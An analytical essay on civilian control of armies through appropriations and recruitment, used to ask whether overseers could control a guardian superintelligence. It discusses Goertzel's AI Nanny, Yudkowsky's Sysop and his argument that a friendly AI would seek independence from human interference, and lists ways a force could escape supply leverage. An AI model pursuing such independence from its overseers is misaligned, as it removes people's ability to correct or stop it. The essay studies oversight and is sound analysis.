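# Civilian Control Through Money, Supplies and Recruits, and Whether It Could Hold a Guardian Superintelligence

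## How an armed force can be controlled through what it needs

Civilian control of the military means that people outside the armed forces decide what those forces do. Some of this control rests on law, some on the habits of officers who have never seriously considered disobeying, and a good deal on the army's material needs. An army needs food, pay and fuel, as well as recruits to replace the soldiers whose terms end each year. If outsiders provide these, the army has a reason to listen to them, whatever its officers think. It is an old question whether generals who find their own money still have that reason. The same question applies to artificial intelligence, because at least two writers have described a machine that would guard humanity against catastrophe with robots, factories or something stronger at its disposal.

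The *power of the purse* is a legislature's authority to grant, limit or refuse public money, here for armed forces. Legislators use it by passing *appropriations*, which are laws that permit officials to spend a stated sum on a stated purpose for a stated time. Much of the legislature's control comes from the time limit. If a law lets a defence ministry spend a certain amount on soldiers' pay until the end of the fiscal year, the permission then lapses and the ministry has to request a new one. Legislators don't have to pass a second law to stop the pay, so even an assembly too divided to punish its own generals can cut off their money by failing to renew the budget.

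Refusing an appropriation restrains an armed force indirectly, by cutting off the supplies and labor the money would have bought. Farmers, fuel companies and the soldiers themselves expect payment, so depots run empty some weeks or months after the legislature refuses the money. The refusal would have no effect if those people kept working unpaid, or if the force needed none of them.

*Overseers* are the people or institutions meant to direct and restrain an armed force, such as a legislature, a ministry or, for an AI, whatever body its builders put over it. They face the *guardianship dilemma*, which is that a force strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to threaten it. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, use a formal model to dispute the usual conclusions from this. Keeping the force weak would leave the state unprotected. Control through supply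 looks like a way out, because the army can be as strong as anyone likes in battle, provided that it weakens once the overseers stop supplying it.

### Two proposed guardians

A *guardian superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people, with a limited mandate to prevent catastrophes and the physical means to enforce it. Nobody has built one. It would make the guardianship dilemma worse than any army does, because it would have to be stronger than a powerful state's army to stop that state from causing a catastrophe.

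The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls his version an AI Nanny. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) describes a system with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. People would build it to prevent the Singularity (the runaway change he expects once machines far outstrip human intelligence), or to delay it until they understood it better. An earlier specification, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), makes the Nanny roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have "control" of a massive contingent of robots, and "connectivity" to the world's robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation. It would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Until then, strong inhibitions would keep it from changing its own goals, and from doing anything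 that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance.

Goertzel does not say who would own the factories and power stations that keep the Nanny running, or who would have the authority to close them to it. The difference between control and connectivity might matter here, since a factory that receives the Nanny's orders could still have human managers who refuse them. But this argument relies heavily on one word in a sketch that Goertzel calls highly simplified. Two of the Nanny's goals also suggest that people would struggle to withhold what it needs. One is to help end the scarcity of common goods such as food, housing and computers, and a machine that can make computers plentiful for everyone can presumably make them plentiful for itself. The other is to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its remaining goals, which,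 read literally, includes any new device for cutting it off.

Goertzel considers the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake. His entire reply is "Oops." He is more careful elsewhere, granting that the Nanny might misread its own goals and wanting people to become familiar with such a system before they give it too much power.

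The *Sysop* goes much further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, expected that a benevolent superintelligence might turn itself into one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) describes the Sysop as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. To write to the disk, a program on an ordinary computer sends a request to the operating system, which carries it out or returns an error. People would depend on the Sysop in the same way. In Yudkowsky's example, a man could do anything he wanted with the matter he controlled, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house would fail. Yudkowsky also suggests allotting a six-billionth of the Solar System to each person who agreed to live on as software, and the Sysop would refuse requests for more. The guardian would therefore control the resources, and the people it protects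 would have to apply to it for their share.

Yudkowsky explicitly addresses the Sysop's own supplies, starting with what counts as a conservative assumption. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes few vehicles, while a conservative engineer assumes far too many, most of them heavy trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster would assume that an AI must work within the world economy and cooperate with humans to survive. Yudkowsky thinks a cautious designer should instead assume that the AI has its own powerful nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) and that nobody can count on bargaining with it. Money would not control such an AI either, because it would not care how much money anyone owned.

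That makes the nanotechnology mainly a stress test for the AI's goals, but Yudkowsky also meant it as a forecast. He called a very fast rise to extreme technological power the most likely outcome. He suggested that an AI able to solve protein folding could get to nanotechnology in the time two commercial laboratories take to fill its orders, one for custom DNA and the other for proteins made from that DNA. The AI would still need people to fill those orders, at least until it had nanotechnology.

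A year earlier, in the mailing-list post *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, Yudkowsky (2000) had argued that an AI with the goal of being friendly to humans will remove any human interference with that goal (though not the humans). It would therefore invent nanotechnology and "become independent of human interference". On this argument, a competent guardian would try to escape its suppliers even if it had no bad intentions, because their threat to cut off its power would be an obstacle to its work.

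Both men put the restraint inside the guardian's goals. They think this is safe for much the same reason: power tends to corrupt because of human psychology, which a well-designed machine would not share. That may be true, and if the designers get the goals right, control over supplies is unnecessary. But overseers want that control in case the designers get the goals wrong, and they would not have it over a guardian that supplies itself.

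### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out a general account of how one party keeps leverage over another, with friendships, courtships and loans in mind. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he argued that power belongs to the relation between people or groups, and objected to the habit of treating it as something that one of them simply has. The same man may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so "X has power" means little unless we say over whom.

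He defines it through *dependence*. The dependence of actor A on actor B, written $D_{ab}$, rises with A's investment in goals that B can help or hinder, and falls as those goals become available to A elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too: a supplier at ruinous prices is only partly an alternative. The power of A over B, written $P_{ab}$, is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. Emerson then equates the two, once in each direction:

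$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}, \qquad P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

Let A be the overseers and B the armed force. The overseers' power over the force, $P_{ab}$, equals the force's dependence on them for pay, food or fuel, $D_{ba}$. The force's power over the overseers, $P_{ba}$, equals their dependence on it for protection. Emerson calls the difference, $P_{ab} - P_{ba}$, a power advantage. He leaves it to experiment to determine how the two ingredients of dependence combine, so the equations can show whether power rises or falls but not by how much. *Self-sufficient AI* means AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves with no human work. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, which Ajeya Cotra edits, describes a scenario in which every human drops dead and the AIs carry on. In this limiting case, $D_{ba}$ for material supplies would be zero, so the overseers would have no power over the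 AI through those supplies.

Emerson argues that two parties who depend heavily and equally on each other still have a lot of power over each other. An unequal relation is less stable, because the stronger side is tempted to use its advantage, which leads the weaker side to seek relief. The weaker side can restore the balance in four ways: wanting the goods less, finding them elsewhere, making the stronger side value the relation more, or denying the stronger side alternatives.

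An army or a guardian can weaken this control in four ways. It can learn to live on less, find another paymaster, make itself more valuable to its overseers, or ensure that they have no other protector. Goertzel's Nanny comes close to the last of these by design, since its mandate to block threatening technologies would presumably rule out a rival guardian.

### Four conditions for leverage

*Leverage* is the ability to change what a force does by threatening to withhold something it depends on. Emerson's two equations nearly give the conditions for leverage, but they need two additions because armed forces keep stocks and carry weapons.

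1. **The force needs the input.** This is the first half of Emerson's definition of dependence. Need is specific. An army that has lost its funds for dress uniforms fights as well as before, and an AI that pays nobody will not miss a salary, though it may well miss electricity or replacement chips.
2. **The force cannot replace the input before its stocks run out.** Here the second half of the definition acquires a clock. Emerson asks whether an alternative is available and at what cost. A force with a full warehouse doesn't need an alternative today. It needs one by the day the warehouse is empty.
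3. **The force cannot seize the input.** Emerson's examples include a home builder who depends on a loan agency and a child who depends on playmates. Home builders do not, as a rule, storm the bank. Soldiers might. A granary is easy to take, and a continuing flow of skilled work is harder to take, although armed men can coerce workers as well.
4. **The overseers can bear to withhold it.** This comes from the second equation. A legislature that stops feeding its army in wartime may lose the war. Overseers who switch off a guardian bring back whatever catastrophes it was holding off, and if they find that prospect worse than disobedience, the guardian has no reason to believe the threat.

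Leverage requires all four conditions at once. An army may depend totally on imported fuel and have only one seller, yet still be beyond control if it can seize the port. The Sysop, as Yudkowsky imagines it, fails the first condition because it doesn't depend on human supplies. Whether the Nanny meets it depends on who owns and runs the factories, which Goertzel never specifies. The fourth condition would be hard to meet with either guardian, and it gets harder the better the guardian does its job.

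The second condition can be checked with simple arithmetic. The gap in supply is the time needed to replace the supplier minus the time the stocks last, or zero if the stocks last longer. Suppose a force has 90 days of stocks and its overseers stop deliveries today. If a new supplier could be ready in 120 days, the force would have nothing from day 90 to day 120, a gap of 30 days. If the new supplier could be ready in 80 days, its first deliveries would arrive with ten days of stocks left, and there would be no gap.

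Because the gap is a small difference between two larger numbers, small changes can close it. If the force starts preparing its new supplier when the legislature opens its debate, and the vote comes forty days later, only 80 of the 120 days remain at the cut-off, fewer than the 90 days its stocks will last. A force that cuts its consumption by a quarter can also close the gap, by stretching those stocks to 120 days. Even an intact 30-day gap doesn't guarantee control, because the overseers must hold firm for 90 days before the stocks run out, and then endure up to 30 more with a disabled protector. During those first 90 days, the force is still at full strength and can consider seizing what it needs.

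Views differ on which of these conditions hold, and for whom. One view is that a legislature controls an army by voting its money for limited periods, so the army must regularly ask for more. Another is that an army that constantly needs recruits can't go far beyond what the population is willing to serve in. Sceptics reply that an armed force can find *off-budget income*, meaning money or goods obtained without a vote of the legislature, and that refusing its budget then gives the legislature much less control. Those most pessimistic about AI accept Yudkowsky's assumption and conclude that a self-supplying guardian would need nothing from its overseers. The remaining view is that people could deliberately make a guardian dependent on them by keeping control of some input that it cannot make, replace or take.

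## The view that a legislature controls an army by voting its money

The most confident view of material control is that it already works, because an army's money keeps running out and legislators can demand changes before they vote for more. Bagenstos (2026), in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, describes the American version, in which government agencies have a strong incentive to do what legislators expect because the yearly spending bills give Congress a much more effective remedy than a lawsuit. Bagenstos adds that this depends on both branches of government continuing to treat the spending bills this way.

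### The English settlement

The English Parliament came to this view after giving a king too much money. In 1685 it granted the new king, James II, several taxes for life, and then some temporary duties, partly to put down a rebellion. According to Chafetz (2020), in *Protecting Congress's Power of the Purse and the Rule of Law*, James defeated the rebels and then indicated that he would keep his army. The House of Commons refused to consider his next request for money. A week later James, who had enough money to govern without Parliament, sent it away, and it never sat again in his reign.

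Parliament had already tried punishing ministers. In 1678 the Commons impeached the Earl of Danby, accusing him of maintaining the army with money Parliament had voted for disbanding it. Danby spent five years in the Tower of London, but the army had already received the money.

After James's overthrow in 1688, Parliament declared in the Bill of Rights of 1689 that nobody could lawfully raise or keep a standing army in peacetime without its consent. A declaration would hardly have stopped a king with his own income, so Parliament also took away most of the Crown's permanent revenue. It replaced the perpetual hearth tax with a land tax that it granted one year at a time, and it limited to four years some customs duties that earlier kings had held for life. The historian G. M. Trevelyan, whom Chafetz quotes, described William III and his ministers coming "cap in hand" to the Commons every year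 and usually having to give something in return.

Parliament also put time limits on the power to discipline the army. English law did not allow martial law in peacetime, and the ordinary courts were too slow to deter deserters. The first Mutiny Act (*An Act for punishing Officers or Soldiers who shall Mutiny or Desert Their Majestyes Service*, on British History Online) let courts-martial sentence mutineers and deserters to death, but only until 10 November 1689 "and noe longer". Later Parliaments kept renewing the power for short terms. In 1694, for example, *An Act for continuing the Act for punishing Officers and Souldiers* extended it for one more year. Chafetz writes that the monarch therefore had to choose each year between disbanding the army, calling a Parliament, and keeping the army at the risk that soldiers would desert without fear of punishment.

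England's army held together when the first Mutiny Act lapsed in 1689, even though the country was fighting in Ireland. The title page in The Grub Street Project's *An Act for punishing officers or soldiers who shall mutiny or desert* shows that the second act received royal assent on 23 December, six weeks after the first expired. Soldiers who still expected their pay could evidently go on obeying for a while without a current act. Expiry gave Parliament a strong bargaining position from one year to the next, but it did not by itself stop the army from functioning.

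### The American two-year limit

The Army Clause of the US Constitution lets Congress raise and support armies, but forbids any appropriation for that purpose "for a longer Term than two Years". The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2* (2024) traces the limit to an argument at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts wanted to cap the peacetime army at two or three thousand men. Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey replied that countries generally prepare for war during peace, and the delegates voted the cap down.

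The delegates instead limited how long each grant of money for the army could last. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina proposed one year, following English practice, and a committee later proposed two. Gerry said he "could not conceive a reason" for the second year. Roger Sherman of Connecticut gave two reasons. Americans would elect the House of Representatives every two years, so the limit would match the life of a Congress. Congress might also be out of session when a one-year grant ran out.

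Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended the clause in *The Federalist*, the newspaper essays they wrote with John Jay to win support for the Constitution. In Federalist 26, Hamilton argued that Congress would have to debate the army and vote on it publicly at least once every two years. He thought an army large enough to threaten the country's liberty could only grow in stages, so conspirators would have to keep winning those votes through successive elections while the opposition party raised the alarm.

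In Federalist 41, Madison answered critics who preferred Britain's practice of voting money for the army one year at a time. He argued that Parliament could choose a longer term whenever it liked, while Congress could never go beyond two years. He also said the navy needed no limit because a government cannot easily turn warships against its own people.

In Federalist 58, Madison called the power of the purse "the most complete and effectual weapon" that a constitution could give the people's representatives. He expected the other side to give way first, even though a government without money hurts the House as well. He argued that the few people in high and lasting office have the most to lose from public danger or a stalled government. His argument is relevant to whether overseers would have the nerve to withhold what the force needs.

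One opponent, writing as Federal Farmer, predicted that Congress would raise an army once and then keep funding it indefinitely. He was right about the modern army, which Congress has funded without a break since the Second World War. Hamilton could have replied that he had promised regular votes, and that an obedient army ought to win them. The renewals don't show which man was right, because they would look much the same whether the army behaved well to get its money or Congress paid regardless.

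### Expiry as the default

If Congress granted the army its money permanently and then changed its mind, both chambers would have to pass a repeal, and the president, who commands the army, could veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. When the money expires, 218 representatives can end it by declining to renew it. They don't need the Senate to agree, and the president has no bill to veto.

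The strongest argument for the view is that an army loses its funding unless the legislature votes to renew it. Scott Levy and Kevin McNellis, in Just Security's *The Army Clause*, point out that voters need to flip only one chamber to end the funding, even halfway through a president's term. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Army Clause*, an essay on the clause's history, goes further and says that the army would cease to exist for lack of money if Congress did nothing. That is the legal theory, but in practice many steps separate a missed vote from the army's disbanding.

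### From the vote to the soldier's pay

Each year the president asks Congress for money for military pay, and the appropriations committees write a bill. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it. The White House budget office then releases the money in portions. The army *obligates* its share, which means it makes a binding commitment to pay someone, and a finance office sends out the payments.

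Congress usually funds pay and daily operations for one fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. Research money typically lasts two years and money for most weapons three. After that, the Pentagon can make no new commitments from an account, but it has five more years to pay for commitments it has already made. So if Congress has not passed a new appropriation by 1 October, the army cannot commit new money for wages, though it may still be able to buy missiles with an earlier year's appropriation.

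The Antideficiency Act gives officials a personal reason to respect the deadline. Congress first passed it in 1870, Chafetz explains, because departments had been making commitments they had no money for and then pressing Congress to cover them. The act bars officials from spending beyond an appropriation and from accepting unpaid work, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Violators risk dismissal or criminal prosecution, so a finance clerk has grounds to refuse a general who orders a payment. The legislature's control depends on such refusals, because the army could keep spending after its appropriation lapsed if clerks kept paying.

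Exceptions to the ban on spending without an appropriation weaken a legislature's control over an army. US government lawyers read the emergency exception very broadly, and troops stay on duty during a funding lapse with their pay owed to them. The army therefore keeps its full strength while legislators are held responsible for the unpaid soldiers. Unpaid soldiers threatened legislatures in England in 1647 and at Newburgh, New York, in 1783.

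The other exception is the Feed and Forage Act, a nineteenth-century law that lets the military departments contract for the current year's necessities without an appropriation. It covers clothing, food, forage, fuel, quarters, transport and medical supplies, though suppliers are not paid until Congress provides the money. The Act thus exempts the things an army most needs from Congress's ban on departments running up bills. As a result, a lapse in funding constrains an army in the field much more slowly than the two-year rule suggests.

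### The cut-off of August 1973

The best example of this power in use is from the end of the Vietnam War. The last American combat troops left Vietnam in March 1973, but President Richard Nixon kept bombing Cambodia. In May the House voted for the first time to refuse money for the bombing. In June both chambers added an immediate ban on that funding to a spending bill. Nixon vetoed the bill, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

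But the fiscal year at that time ended on 30 June, and much of the government needed new money to stay open. Opponents of the war threatened to attach the ban to one essential bill after another. Nixon accepted a compromise, and on 1 July he signed laws that cut off funds for combat in or over Cambodia, Laos and both Vietnams from 15 August, the day the bombing stopped.

Congress could in principle have done this years earlier. In January 1971 it repealed the resolution that had authorised the war, and at about the same time it barred money for American ground troops in Cambodia, but not for the air war. Members feared looking as if they were abandoning soldiers or prisoners of war, and that fear weakened once both were home. A ban on one use of money is also a new law, which needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, so members who wanted the ban had to wait until Nixon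 needed a bill from them. Even then, the compromise let him continue bombing for another 45 days.

Cutting off the money did end a military campaign on the date Congress had set, but it worked by restraining the president. The air force obeyed its civilian commander before and after the cut-off, and no general tested whether he could keep flying without an appropriation. Much of the evidence for this view is similar. Parliament used money to control kings, and Congress has used it to control presidents, while the army took orders throughout. The 1973 case is therefore weaker evidence about a force that has stopped taking orders from anyone.

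### How the two-year limit weakened

In 1904 the executive branch asked whether the army could contract to pay patent royalties on guns and other equipment without breaking the two-year limit on army funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3*. Solicitor General Henry Hoyt reasoned that the limit did not cover spending to "arm, equip, and render effective" an army that Congress had already raised. The Attorney General relied on this opinion in 1948 to allow longer funding for aircraft. The Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court has never ruled on Hoyt's reading.

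The law professors Matthew Lawrence and Mark Nevitt criticize Hoyt's opinion in *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* (Just Security, 2026). The opinion ran to three pages and cited no founding-era dictionaries, some of which defined "support" as supplying what someone needs. Early Congresses also paid for cannons, clothing and horses in the same short-term laws as wages. The historical argument seems strong, but later practice is harder to interpret. Levy and McNellis write that Congress adopted Hoyt's reading during the Lend-Lease debates of 1941. Lawrence and Nevitt reply that a group of Republicans objected on constitutional grounds at the time and won an amendment adding a two-year limit.

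For a long time the argument had little practical effect, because Congress kept funding most of the military year by year. But in 2025 it passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that gave the military $156 billion to spend over four years. By Lawrence and Nevitt's rough estimate, the share of military funding that complied with the two-year limit fell from 83 to 68 percent. The same law gave immigration enforcement about $170 billion over four years, by Levy and McNellis's count, including about $75 billion for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). *some casual unconstitutionality* (2025), a July post on the law blog Balkinization, objected that one section plainly funded the army for more than four years.

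How much of this money breaks the constitutional limit depends on how the limit is read. The official view, as the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) has described it, is that the limit covers only personnel and operations. On that reading, Levy and McNellis find a violation in "several billion dollars" of the military money, a small part of the total. They would also count ICE as an army, because it is a permanent, armed, centrally commanded force. That argument is weaker, because the clause mentions only armies and the founders who debated it were worried about soldiers.

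But the practical damage is the same whoever is right about the law. The army is detaining migrants at Fort Bliss in Texas with money that lasts until September 2029. A newly elected House that opposed the detentions could not end them by refusing to renew the money. It would need the Senate's agreement, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which the two-year limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

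### Paying the troops without a vote

A lapse in funding in October 2025 tested the default. Congress had passed no appropriation for military pay, and soldiers expected their wages on 15 October. President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to find the money. It used about $8 billion in unspent research and development funds, which remain available for longer than funds for pay. A private donor later gave another $130 million towards military pay. That came to about $100 for each of the roughly 1.3 million active-duty troops, so nearly all the money came from the research funds.

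Congress could have passed a bill to pay the troops, as it had in earlier shutdowns. Bloomberg Government's *Limited Pushback Gives Trump Path to Full Defense Budget Control* (2025) reports that Republican leaders withheld a vote as a tactic in the shutdown fight. They also did not object when the Pentagon was slow to give the legally required account of its transfers. Neither the executive nor Congress met Bagenstos's condition. The executive moved money that Congress had voted for something else, and the leaders of Congress allowed it, partly because few politicians want to argue that soldiers should go unpaid.

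The sums were small compared with what governments have raised to get around a refusing legislature, as in the Prussian budget conflict of the 1860s. The shutdown still shows that letting money expire works only if the executive has no other account to draw on. A department with hundreds of billions of dollars in accounts that expire in different years will often have one.

### Proposals to restore the limit

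Lawrence and Nevitt want to revive the two-year limit for everything the army buys. The Pentagon could still sign long contracts, but Congress would have to vote the money for them at least every two years. Contractors would charge more to cover the risk that Congress might stop paying. Lawrence and Nevitt roughly estimate the extra cost at no more than $20.3 billion a year, or 2.4 percent of defence spending, based on programs elsewhere in government that already work this way. Contractors would add this premium only if they believed that Congress might really withhold the money, so the premium is partly what Congress would pay for its leverage over the army.

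They doubt that the courts will restore the limit in a single ruling, and suggest smaller lawsuits or a future president who refuses to spend four-year money inherited from a predecessor. Levy and McNellis would rather change the rules of Congress so that any member could object to funding for the armed forces or agencies such as ICE that lasted more than two years. An objection would remove the money from the bill unless two-thirds of the chamber voted to keep it. The rule would be stronger in the Senate than in the House, where a simple majority can waive most rules.

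Congress may be moving away from this form of control. In August 2026 it was considering a bill to fund the government automatically whenever appropriations lapse. That would end shutdowns, but *Shutdown Reform's Constitutional Blind Spot* (Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell, 2026) objects that it would also fund the army permanently. Military funding would no longer expire by default, so a president who liked its existing level could veto any cut, and 34 senators would be enough to sustain the veto.

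### Funding the Iran war

The war that the United States began against Iran in late February 2026 is a harder test of the power of the purse. Congress did not authorise it. In June both chambers passed a resolution directing Trump to end the war, but he ignored the resolution, Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. The House passed another in September by 220 votes to 204, and the Senate rejected it on 19 November by 51 to 48.

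Refusing new money did not end the war either. According to CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*, Republicans sought up to $73 billion for it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The plan stalled in a Senate dispute over an unrelated voting bill. The fighting continued, and by 13 November the Pentagon put the cost at $48.3 billion. The administration had evidently fought for more than eight months largely on money and munitions that Congress had already provided.

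Democrats then turned to the stopgap funding bill that Congress had to pass by 11 December. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand planned an amendment to stop new money for offensive operations. It would need 51 votes, and the Democratic caucus had 47, according to WXXI News' *Gillibrand seeks to block Iran war funding ahead of shutdown deadline* (2026). On 1 December, Senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley released a more detailed text. Truthout's *Democrats Unveil Language to Cut Off Funding for "Offensive" Strikes on Iran* reports that it would also cut off money for the naval blockade of Iranian ports, while allowing intelligence work and defence against attacks.

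The Democrats had too few votes to add the ban, but enough to block the bill, because a stopgap needs 60 votes in the Senate. Blocking it would close much of the government and delay soldiers' pay, although the 2025 shutdown suggests the Pentagon might find the money for their pay elsewhere. Several Democrats hesitated to block it.

A trade looked more likely. The Pentagon wanted money to replace the munitions it had fired. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats push plan to condition supplemental defense funds* (2026) reports that Duckworth was open to $48 billion, less than the roughly $70 billion the administration had requested. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said she was open to reasonable restrictions on the extra money. In early December the two sides were still negotiating, and Democrats were due to take the Senate majority in January.

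Senator Peter Welch of Vermont doubted that a funding ban would be enough. He warned in Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026) that Trump could move money around within the Pentagon and that Congress might have to go to court. In 1973 Congress dealt with this problem by extending its ban to money it had already appropriated, but it needed Nixon's signature.

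## The view that an army is restrained by its need for recruits

Some people think that an army's need for recruits restrains it more than its need for money. Even if the Pentagon can find money in another account, for example, it still needs trained pilots. A government can borrow money, print it or move it from one purpose to another, but it has to get soldiers from its own population or pay foreigners to serve.

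Civilians can decline to enlist, soldiers can leave when their terms end, and reservists (part-time soldiers with civilian jobs) can fail to report. These refusals take effect at very different speeds. An army of 100,000 soldiers who each serve five years needs 20,000 recruits a year. If recruitment falls by half, the army shrinks by 10,000 a year and settles at 50,000 after five years. Reservists, by contrast, can ground a squadron within weeks by staying at home.

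This restraint depends on how many recruits an army has compared with how many it needs. Soldiers may also refuse to fire on a crowd because they sympathise with it, but they could do that even in an army with more recruits than it needs.

### Votes in exchange for service

In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism*, the political scientist Margaret Levi (1997) asks why citizens of democracies give their governments more soldiers and taxes than force alone could extract. She argues that most people consent conditionally, and are more likely to serve if they think the government is treating them fairly and other citizens are doing their share.

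Governments in the nineteenth century became much better at finding men of military age. But Levi writes in her chapter *The Price of Citizenship* that they also had to appease the people whose service they wanted, including people who could not vote. One result was that governments stopped letting richer conscripts avoid service by paying a fee or hiring a substitute.

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni 2008) presents a formal model of a similar bargain. A rich minority rules a poorer majority and may have to fight a foreign enemy. Each rich person earns $A_H$ and each poor person earns a smaller amount, $A_L$. The country wins a war only if enough of the poor fight hard. If it loses, the enemy takes a share $s$ of everyone's income in every later period, so each rich person loses $sA_H$ per period. The poor lose income too, but no single soldier's effort decides the war,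 and commanders can't fully see who is trying. Each soldier is therefore tempted to hold back unless he expects a reward for fighting.

The rulers could promise to share their income with the soldiers, but they would be tempted to stop paying once peace looked secure. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because a poor majority can then tax the rich itself. The rulers might break a promise of votes too once the war is over, but in the model they keep it because a second war is fairly likely to follow soon, and soldiers they had cheated would not fight hard in it.

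What the rulers concede depends on $s$, the share they would lose in a defeat. If $s$ is small, they would rather risk losing the war than concede anything. If $s$ is very large, soldiers can believe a promise of money, because breaking it would be too dangerous, so the rulers keep power. The rulers extend the vote only when $s$ is in between. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and the United States steadily extended the vote. They apply the model only to mass conscript armies, since professional volunteers don't give rulers the same reason to bargain with the whole population.

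In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether states gave men the vote in exchange for military service. In 1,371 country-years (one country observed for one year) when some men still could not vote, they counted 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men. They estimate that a country with conscription had an 11.9 percent chance of extending the vote in a year of war and a 2.3 percent chance in a year of peace. Without conscription, the chance was about 1.5 percent in war or peace. Conscription had no such effect on votes for women, whom states rarely conscripted, so it is less likely that these wars encouraged reform of every kind.

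This is decent evidence that rulers granted the vote in exchange for soldiers, though 47 cases are not many. It is much weaker evidence that the soldiers gained any control over the army. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and wider moves to democracy, and conscript armies were no less likely to stage coups. After Otto von Bismarck gave all German men the vote in 1871, the army still answered to the emperor.

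### Why mass armies came and went

Rulers need to bargain with the whole population only if they need a large part of it to fight. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012) that transport and weapons largely determined when rulers needed so many soldiers. They collected army sizes for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and compared the sizes in years when those powers were at war.

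| Century | Average army in war years | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Before railways, an army mostly ate what it could find nearby. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they stayed put, and an army of millions would have starved sooner. France made the first major military use of railways in its Italian campaign of 1859. Onorato and colleagues estimate that wartime armies were about two million men larger after 1859, allowing for fixed differences between countries. They found no comparable jump after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. Most of the powers that adopted universal conscription did so after the railways arrived, including Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in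 1916.

The trend reversed from about 1970, when cruise missiles and other guided weapons let armies hit distant targets precisely. The share of the population under arms in wartime fell back to roughly its pre-1859 level. Soviet planners anticipated this in the late 1970s, when they feared that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army west across Europe. The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Countries that acquired cruise missiles may also have had other reasons to shrink their armies.

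Rulers with enough money could avoid bargaining with their own people even earlier. On paper, Sweden had 19 percent of its population under arms in 1632, but this figure includes many foreigners. In several key battles late in the Thirty Years War, foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the forces under Swedish command. A population's refusal to serve is therefore a weak restraint on a government that can afford mercenaries.

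The United States ended its draft in 1973, and *The Evolution of U.S. Military Policy from the Constitution to the Present* (Gentile, Linick and Shurkin, 2017) describes today's army as having no plan for mass conscription. Such an army needs the consent of far fewer people than a mass army does, although it may depend heavily on each of them.

### Israel's reservists in 2023

In early 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu's government set out to limit the Israeli Supreme Court's authority and give politicians more say in choosing judges. Reservists in the air force and special units threatened to stop serving. The law obliges most reservists to report, and only about 11 percent are volunteers, according to JURIST's *Israel dispatch* (2023). But pilots and special forces serve more often than other reservists, and much of this extra duty is voluntary. Guy Ziv argues in American University's *How Israel's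 Military Reservists Have Fought for Its Democracy* (2025) that these reservists had leverage because they provided Israel's most critical military capabilities.

In March, Defence Minister Yoav Gallant learned that up to 30 percent of reservists had ignored call-ups, according to Monash Lens' *Israeli protests*. He publicly asked for a halt to the judicial overhaul, warning that the turmoil in the army endangered national security. Netanyahu dismissed him, and the protests grew. On 27 March Netanyahu postponed the overhaul, including the change to how Israel chooses its judges.

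The reservists were not the only source of pressure for the delay. OSW's *A tactical pause* (2023) describes street protests of up to 700,000 people, and strikes or strike threats at banks, hospitals, the Tel Aviv airport and the port of Ashdod. The reservists clearly influenced Gallant, but nobody can say whether Netanyahu would have given way to them without the strikes.

The government returned in July with a narrower bill to stop courts from overturning ministers' decisions as unreasonable. About 10,000 army reservists said they would stop reporting if it passed. So did 1,142 air force reservists, including drone operators and about 500 aircrew, as Lappin reported in *IDF now must wait and see if reservists fulfill no-show threat*. More than 160 reserve officers at air force headquarters announced they were stopping immediately, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The coalition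 passed the bill anyway on 24 July, 64 to 0, with the opposition boycotting the vote.

The legislators may have doubted the threat. Lappin notes that the vast majority of reservists had kept serving until then, despite months of warnings. The damage would also have come slowly. The day after the vote, the army said that its readiness was starting to weaken (Elbaz-Alush and Glickman, *Military says operational readiness compromised as reservists stop volunteering*). But its chief spokesman, Daniel Hagari, insisted that it was still ready for operations and that the harm would come if reservists stayed away in the long term (The Irish Times, *We serve the kingdom, not the king*, 2023).

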